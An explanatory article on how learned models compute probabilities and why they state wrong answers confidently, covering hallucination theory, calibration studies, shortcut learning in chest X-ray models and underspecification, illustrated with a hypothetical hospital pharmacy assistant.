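# Why learned models give confident wrong answers, and how such answers are detected and corrected before release

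## How a learned model turns data into answers

Machine learning makes computer programs out of data. Engineers set up a program with many adjustable numbers instead of writing rules for telling a frog from a truck or for answering a question. A procedure then changes those numbers until the program's output agrees with a set of examples. Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Machine Learning* (2017) depicts this process as stirring a "big pile of linear algebra". Data go in through a funnel, and answers collect in a box. When one figure asks what happens if the answers are wrong, the other replies that you "just stir the pile until they start looking right".

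This process produces a learned model. Two kinds are language models, which produce text and run chatbots, and classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. People act on the answers of both, and both sometimes assign a very high probability to a wrong answer or state it in a tone that expresses no doubt.

Munroe's pile of linear algebra is a fair picture of how a model works. Linear algebra is arithmetic on lists and tables of numbers, and a model mostly multiplies these together. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that multiplying such tables, called matrices, made up 99.80% of the arithmetic in one layer of BERT, an early Google text model, but only 61% of the running time, because moving numbers in memory is slow. *FIGFLEX* (2026) reports that the main matrix multiplications take 71–85% of the time per request for a compressed copy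 of Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers. Language Log's *Machine learning* attributes the revival of neural networks in the 2000s mostly to faster linear-algebra hardware, which chip makers first built for video games.

Experts can write down every step of a learned model's calculation, but they mostly lack an explanation of what its billions of fitted numbers do in combination. The reader-written commentary *1838* on explain xkcd therefore goes too far when it says that the comic's vague description is close to the understanding most experts have. The comic's joke about stirring also leaves out that training moves each number in a definite direction, towards agreement with particular data. Much of the trouble with confident wrong answers arises because a model can agree with that data and still be wrong.

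### From an input to a probability

A model computes only with numbers, so its input must be numeric. A photograph is already a grid of brightness values. For text, a program splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's long list of numbers in a table.

The model next multiplies the list by a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers called weights. This gives a new list in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. For example, if the input is (2, 3) and the matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first row gives 2 + 3 = 5 and the second gives 2 − 3 = −1. The model then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so (5, −1) becomes (5, 0). This step lets the model represent curves and exceptions. Without it, stacking matrices would be pointless,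 because multiplying by two matrices in turn is always equivalent to multiplying by a single one. A second matrix, with the rows (1, 2), (0.2, 1) and (0, 3), turns (5, 0) into the final scores 5, 1 and 0.

Large models do this with far longer lists and many more layers. Language models also use an operation called attention, which mixes information between positions in the text, but the arithmetic is still about this simple.

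The final scores can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

| Option | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Loss if the data give this option as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.41 | 97.6% | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 1.8% | 4.02 |
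| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.7% | 5.02 |

This calculation does not check whether an answer is correct. If A, B and C are three doses of a medicine and B is the correct one, A still gets 97.6%, because its score is four points above the next highest. Only the gaps between scores matter, so 105, 101 and 100 give the same percentages, as do −5, −9 and −10. The percentages must also add up to 100, apart from rounding, so if all three doses are wrong, they still share all of the probability.

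A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), works through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token. It usually picks at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities without changing the model's weights, by dividing the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, "all" rises to 95%; at 10, it drops to 27%.

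A model answers a question the same way it continues any other text, by predicting the next token. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" it should assign a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles", to "Darwin". It also produces "I don't know" token by token, and only when the predicted probabilities favor those tokens.

### Stirring with a direction

Before training, the weights are random and the answers are worthless. To improve them, the training procedure needs a loss, a single number for how badly the output disagrees with an example. The usual choice is cross-entropy. When each example has one recorded answer, the formula comes down to

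loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer in the data. The last column of the table shows it at work. If the data give A, the loss is almost nothing. If they give B, it is 4.02. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training penalises most heavily a near-certain answer that the data contradict.

Calculus then gives, for every weight in the model, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to an option's score is that option's probability, minus 1 if it is the option in the data. If the data give B, the slopes for A, B and C are 0.976, −0.982 and 0.007. Subtracting them from the scores gives about 4.02, 1.98 and −0.01, which raises B's probability from 1.8% to 11.3%. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, in smaller steps, averaged over many examples that would move the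 weights in different directions. Training would make the same adjustment if B were a misprint.

Karpathy's *microgpt* implements a complete small language model, including its training, in 200 lines of Python, and describes everything beyond that as efficiency. The model has 4,192 weights, and Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026) reports that its loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37 over 1,000 training steps. Converted from logarithms, this means the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 1 in 27 (3.7%), which is blind guessing, to a little over 9%.

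Language models do most of their learning this way, by predicting the next token in enormous collections of text. This stage is called pretraining. Nobody has to write an answer for each example, because the text already contains the next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all positions. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages that usually follow. In instruction tuning, the model trains with the same loss on examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The feedback can also be automatic. For example, a program can check a sum or run a piece of code and reward the model if the result passes. Over the course of training, the model therefore has to agree first with the text of the web, then with somebody's idea of a good response,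 and then with the verdict of a grader, meaning whatever person, program or model marks the output.

### Agreement with the data, and a correct answer in a new case

Course notes from Duke University distinguish machine learning from ordinary curve-fitting by its aim of predicting new cases, since the correct answers for the training data are already known. Engineers therefore fit the model to one part of their data, the training data, and measure its error on another, the test data. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains why the training data cannot serve both purposes. The model depends on the training data, so its error there is a biased estimate of its error elsewhere. The model is already fixed when it is tested on fresh data, so measuring its error there amounts to estimating an average.

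Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how far apart the two measurements can be. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained a network of about 1.6 million weights on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled a ship, and trained the same network again. Both times, the network's answers matched the labels on 100% of the training photographs. On test photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on the original labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. With some of the other networks, the loss on the random labels fell to zero, which by the formula above means that the probability on each random label had risen to practically 100%.

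In the older view, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs it, a network that could represent only simple patterns would have had a high training error on random labels. These networks had enough capacity to memorise the labels instead. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type language models, or roughly 675 megabytes for the largest model they trained, which had 1.5 billion weights. In their experiments, models memorised until this capacity was full, and began to learn general patterns in place of particular examples only as the data outgrew it. A low training loss therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned the subject or memorised the answers.

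A test set can distinguish a model that has learned general patterns from one that has memorized answers only if the test questions stay out of training. This is hard to guarantee for language models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that models now train on huge, barely sorted crawls of the internet, so testers neither know nor control what a model has already seen. A worse model may therefore score higher because it saw more of the test material in training. The safeguard is a held-out set, which contains questions used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it.

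A model that does well on a clean test can still give users wrong answers, because the loss rewards agreement with the data, while the user wants a correct answer in a new case. Agreement with the data often does lead to correct answers, as it did for the network with true labels, because the labels were mostly right and the new photographs resembled the old ones. The training procedure ensures neither condition. If thousands of web pages repeat an outdated dose, putting more probability on that dose lowers the loss, and a test set drawn from the same pages would count the result as a success. If the new case is of a kind that was rare or absent in the data (a distribution shift), a low loss is weak evidence that the answer will be correct. Jurafsky and Martin write that pretraining and related algorithms have no way to ensure that the generated text is true.

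### Three things that people call confidence

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy wants an assistant, built on a language model, that answers staff questions about medicine doses. Before deciding whether to release it, the pharmacy tests it on 1,000 held-out questions and marks the results against reference answers. The assistant gets 850 right and 100 wrong, and declines the other 50. On the wards there will be no reference answers to show which answers are wrong, so a pharmacist will want to know how confident the assistant is. "Confident" could mean any of three things here.

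Suppose one of the 100 wrong answers reads "The dose is 250 mg twice a day. I am 95% sure." The model gave the token "250" a softmax probability, say 70%, which is the internal probability. Ordinary users never see it, and it is harder to interpret for longer answers, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and different wordings of the same dose split the total between them. The "95%" is a stated percentage. The model produced it by choosing likely next tokens, as it produces all text, so it is not a reading of the internal probability and need not match the 70%. Even without a number, "The dose is" has a surer tone than "the dose is probably". The internal probability and the stated percentage are both measures of confidence, and they can disagree, but a sure tone is a matter of style and needs a separate name.

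A model's stated confidence often disagrees with the probability it assigns internally to its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 openly available models to choose among fixed answers and rate their confidence in the choice from 0 to 10, then compared the rating with the softmax probability of the chosen option. At the level of individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. Part of the reason is that instruction-tuned models tended to have internal probabilities near 100% and ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare. This clustering is worst in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9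 billion weights, when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, give one near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Tone might still be useful if a model used its hedges consistently, with "I think" always reflecting about the same internal confidence, even if people would use the phrase differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated internal confidence from how rarely a model's repeated answers contradicted one another, and averaged it for each hedging phrase. Within one set of questions, the averages matched the model's confidence fairly well. For OpenAI's GPT-5, they were off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set they were off by 0.26, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and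 0.12. Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence across sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the agreement in order for Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A pharmacist could perhaps learn something from whether the assistant hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "I think".

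All of these studies compare one signal from a model with another. Calibration is a separate property. It describes whether the internal 70% or the stated 95% matches how often such answers are right, and measuring it requires answers that have been marked right or wrong.

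## Why predicting text well still produces plausible falsehoods

A model can be well calibrated about a fact it has never seen and still state it wrongly. Suppose that nothing in the training data gives a certain woman's birthday, so the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.27%. These probabilities are as accurate as the data allow. But the program has to pick a next token, so it prints "She was born on 4 March", in the same confident tone it would use for a birthday that appeared in the data a thousand times. Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model presents a plausible false statement as fact.

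Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed this observation into a set of theorems in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each made up an answer, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Errors in the training text can cause such answers, but the theorems show that a model that predicts the text well will generate certain kinds of falsehood even if the text contains no errors.

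### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues link writing true statements to recognising them. In the recognition task, which they call "is it valid?", a classifier labels a plausible statement as either valid or an error. Half the test statements come from the same source as the training data, which is assumed to contain only valid statements, and the other half are errors picked at random.

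Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let E be the number of plausible errors. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/E, the label is "valid"; otherwise it is "error". Theorem 1 then connects the model's mistakes as a classifier to its mistakes as a writer:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
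|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that a response the model generates is an error | 19.9% |
| err_iiv | Share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong | 10% |
| V | Number of valid responses | 2 per question |
| E | Number of plausible errors | 364 per question |
| δ | Gap between the model's output and the data in the share of responses with a probability above 1/E | 0 |

When the last two terms are small, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements. (Theorem 2 extends this to questions and answers. It uses the largest V and the smallest E that any question has.)

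For example, suppose people ask equally often about the birthdays of 100 people. The training data gave 80 of the dates, and the model memorised them. For the other 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Used as a classifier, the model labels every answer about the 80 known people correctly. For the other 20, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels all of them errors, including the true ones. Those true dates are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the model misclassifies 10% of the whole test. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.5% − 0, or about 19.5%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses on 20% of the questions and is right once in 365 guesses.

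The proof deals separately with the two ways of misclassifying a statement. If a false statement is above the cut-off, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, but it makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If a true statement is below the cut-off, the proof uses δ. Statements below the cut-off make up some share of the data (20% in the example), and when δ is small they make up about the same share of the model's output. There are only V true statements, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E, so very little of that output can be true and the rest must be false.

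### Facts that appear only once

To use the theorem, we need to know how many facts the model has had no chance to learn. Nobody can count these directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once. Each of those 20 birds, and none of the others, would have been new to a list of the other 99 sightings. So the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is about 20%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

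Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to "arbitrary facts". In this setting each question has one correct answer, drawn at random, so that no other fact helps to predict it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Theorem 3 holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

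If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum depends on the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the formula gives 19% for a billion examples and less than 8% for a million. For ten thousand, the correction is so large that the formula guarantees no minimum error rate.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains why better training would not help. The training data contain no information about the unseen birthdays, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training ended. A classifier fixed before that draw can do no better on them, on average, than a coin toss. The supplement also describes a simple calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and guesses uniformly on the rest.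 Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so that estimate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The simple model in the supplement answers every singleton correctly and errs only on facts that never appeared in the training text. The singletons only indicate how many such facts there are. The error rate applies when users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask mostly about obscure people, they will see more errors.

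National capitals are the opposite case. Nearly every capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. For cases between these extremes, Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026), which they say largely supports the link between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

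Medicine doses fit the theory less well than birthdays do. The dose of a rarely used medicine may appear in a single leaflet, but doses aren't random, and related medicines often have similar ones. There are also far fewer plausible answers. If a question has only four plausible wrong doses, 2/E is 50%, so a singleton rate of 20% doesn't guarantee any errors. The memorise-and-guess model would still get about 16% wrong, since one guess in five would be right. The theory is therefore a good reason for the pharmacy to test rare medicines separately, but the pharmacy can't use it to calculate the error rate.

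### A model that represents the problem badly

A model can give wrong answers even about things its training data contain if its structure does not suit the problem. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability after both openings, and do the same for "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

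Theorem 4, the general result, covers questions with C options and exactly one right answer. If opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given design can reach, then err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is ½, so the error rate is at least ½. A design that uses more of the preceding words would lower this bound, but more training text would not.

The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports ten trials in which DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, V3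 failed because it lacked a procedure for counting letters, rather than a fact.

Invented references to scientific papers are an awkward case for the theory. Publications tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. This reply is consistent with the theorem, but it means a low singleton rate does not predict few errors, so a model's reliability on frequently mentioned facts still has to be tested.

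The preprint lists further causes. Some problems are computationally hard, such as decrypting a message without the key. Others differ from the training data. A model may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because that version of the riddle is rare.

### What the argument assumes

Training data do contain errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate, so the minimum would still apply. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory's predecessor, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, defines facts as statements that belong to the documents from which the training text comes. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is true. The 2026 theorems allow any division into valid statements and errors, but they assume that the data contain none of the errors, so neither version covers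 falsehoods that a model learns from its training text, such as an outdated dose.

Everything else depends on the assumption that δ is small, which pretraining tends to make true. Suppose we multiply all probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor, then rescale every probability so that the total is again 100%. At a factor of 1, which changes nothing, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor equals δ in size. If δ is not zero, some such adjustment lowers the loss, and training favors changes that do so. Having a small δ is a weaker property than ordinary calibration because it concerns a single cut-off. δ also measures a difference between the model's text and the training text, whereas ordinary calibration compares confidence with results.

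A model can avoid all these errors by abstaining. In the birthday example, it could answer "I don't know" for the 20 unseen people. The theorem allows this because δ would rise to 20% and cancel the minimum. But pretraining discourages abstaining. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9, on an unseen birthday. If it puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 10% over the dates, the loss rises to 8.2 whenever the text gives a date. Adding abstentions to the training text helps only in proportion to how often they appear. If 30% of the texts about obscure people said "I don't know", a calibrated model would abstain 30% of the time and invent a date the other 70%.

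Several writers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say this is true only of calibrated pretrained models. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same argument, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) seems to contradict this because it defines hallucination differently. As Web Directions explains, a model hallucinates in their sense whenever it fails to reproduce the output of a computable function exactly. By that standard, "I don't know" is normally a hallucination too, so their theorem has little bearing on whether a model can avoid stating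 falsehoods.

The database program proves that a model without hallucinations can exist, but it would be a poor assistant. Theoretical work that the preprint cites, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce part of the valid range. It is therefore useful for a pharmacy to know how many correct answers it would lose by making the assistant abstain more.

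Training after pretraining can change how a model handles uncertainty, because it rewards more than matching the text. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on a grader's verdicts. In principle, this stage could teach a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations largely on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score.

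### Why a model answers when it should abstain

The statistical theory treats the model as a table of probabilities and does not describe what happens inside it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using a mix of answerable questions, questions with no definite answer, and questions whose supporting text lacked the answer.

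Before the model writes its first token, the measure takes the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracts the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. On one unanswerable question, the small model Qwen 3.5 4B had a gap of +3.25. After the softmax, that made the most probable first token of an answer about 26 times as probable as that of an abstention. The sign of the gap correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

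The gap was generally smaller for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the larger gap about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and question sets. Even so, the gap favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models had some information that they should abstain, but often too little of it reached the final scores.

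To find out where it was lost, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head, and each block of ordinary matrix arithmetic between the attention heads, an adjustable setting between off and on. They then adjusted all the settings together to widen the gap on answerable questions and shrink it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every setting toward on or every setting toward off. They counted a component as important if its setting resisted this push, as about 5% typically did. The components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstaining tended to be in later layers, where they often failed to cancel the support for answering that had already built up.

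Interventions mostly support this picture. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the unwarranted answers. The picture fits less well with the result of removing the components that promote answering, which caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). These components evidently help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so they do not simply promote answers.

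A small classifier that read the components' separate contributions judged answerability correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the sign of the gap. The final score adds these contributions together, which discards information that would have helped. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the failure as one of control rather than knowledge. They also cite earlier work which found that circuits that recognise familiar names can misfire and produce hallucinations. In the pharmacy, an assistant might recognise the name of a medicine and supply a dose it never learned.

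A model can also get a question wrong when it is capable of the right answer, a case their experiments don't cover. The simplest cause is random sampling. If the model assigns the correct dose a probability of 70%, about three runs in ten will give a different answer. The way the model works through a question also matters, as with the letters of "DEEPSEEK". Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies that found signs of correctness in a model's internal activations, sometimes before it had written anything. More training text is unlikely to fix these errors, because the model already has what it needs to answer correctly.

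### Which of these errors have faded

Much of the evidence about hallucinations comes from models that are no longer current. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original one. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

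The expired findings include letter counting and fabricated citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results to mean that the best current models invent citations at a rate at or near zero. Some other models still invent them. Findings are judged expired based on a trend, so the effect can remain strong in a particular model.

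The number of invented references in published papers has risen. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, across a collection that also includes preprints. Topaz told CBS News that an AI app had put a fake citation into one of his papers, and that the citation got past several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

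These findings are compatible because the total number of citation errors can rise even as the error rate per citation falls. Papers take months to appear, many more people now write with AI, and, as Topaz noted in comments that UA.News reported, not all of them use the newest models.

Hallucinations in niche domains have declined but not disappeared, roughly as the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts. A better design, or writing out steps, can fix letter counting for every word at once, but neither can supply a fact missing from the training data. When a question depends on such a fact, the model has to abstain or look up the answer. A few findings are weak evidence for a general rule, and Queen and Zou did not set out to test the theory. Still, the pharmacy would benefit from including many rarely prescribed medicines among its 1,000 questions, since a test mostly about common ones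 could miss the errors most likely to remain.

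## Models that pass the test for the wrong reasons

The pharmacy assistant may have reached some of its 850 right answers for reasons that will not hold on the wards. Suppose nearly every test question about one medicine concerns an adult who should take 500 mg. A model that always answers "500 mg" will do well on those questions without using any information about the patient. The medicine's name is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no dependable link to it. Shortcuts lower the loss just as real knowledge does, and a held-out set drawn from the same data usually contains the same shortcuts.

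### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

The classic example comes from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network has about 7 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but the study shows unusually clearly how a shortcut works.

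The 158,323 X-rays came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. The researchers trained the main model on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, keeping back a fifth of the patients from those two systems for testing. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

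| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did worse in Indiana than on the combined test, but it also did worse at each of its own two hospitals. The combined test was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. In roughly 73% of the pairs that AUC compares, the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

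A second network, trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but cropping these out would not have stopped it from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% probability from each of 36 regions, on average.

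To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the combined test but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

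The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the main model runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Part of the difference between hospitals came from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

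Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two public collections when the test left out images with drains. A model that detects drains could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

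### Right answers about a missing picture

Newer and much larger models also use shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the picture and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

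The researchers then altered the answer options to find out how GPT-5 answered questions without the picture. Reordering the options reduced its score without the picture to 32.0%, and replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones reduced it to 20.0%, the level of guessing. With the picture, the irrelevant options made the questions easier, as expected, and GPT-5 scored 90.9%. Without the picture, a model that picks answers from familiar sets of options loses its clue when the set changes. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the training data. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the picture because it usually declined to answer, which is what a hospital would want.

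A held-out test set gives little protection against this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public part of a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On the held-out part, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions in both parts had the same hidden patterns, so learning those patterns was enough. The researchers also asked leading models of late 2025 about pictures that nobody had attached, and on average the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time.

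### Equal scores, different behaviour

The hospital shortcut improved the score on the combined test, so standard training favoured it. In other cases, a good method and a bad one fit the training data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in how they work.

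One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two settings fit the first weeks equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

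The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary test were not reliably the best on the altered photographs, so the test score was little help in choosing between them.

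Calibration can differ in the same way. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease were tested on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Suppose the pharmacy has two versions of its assistant, each with 850 right answers. One may work out doses from the patient's weight while the other recalls typical doses. Their totals would not show this difference, which could matter a great deal on a children's ward. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between two unrelated models on 230 questions about over-the-counter painkillers. Qwen2.5-14B scored 53.0% and GPT-4o-mini 54.3%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the doses that the rules prohibited, while GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%.

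### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar cases

The softmax calculation does not measure how familiar an input is, so a model's confidence may not drop when the input is unlike its training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a model can become more confident the further an input moves from its training data. ReLU is the step that replaced negative numbers with zero in the earlier worked example, where the input (2, 3) gave option A a probability of 97.6%. Doubling the input to (4, 6) doubles the scores from 5, 1 and 0 to 10, 2 and 0, which raises A's probability to 99.96%. At ten times the original input, A's probability is practically 100%.

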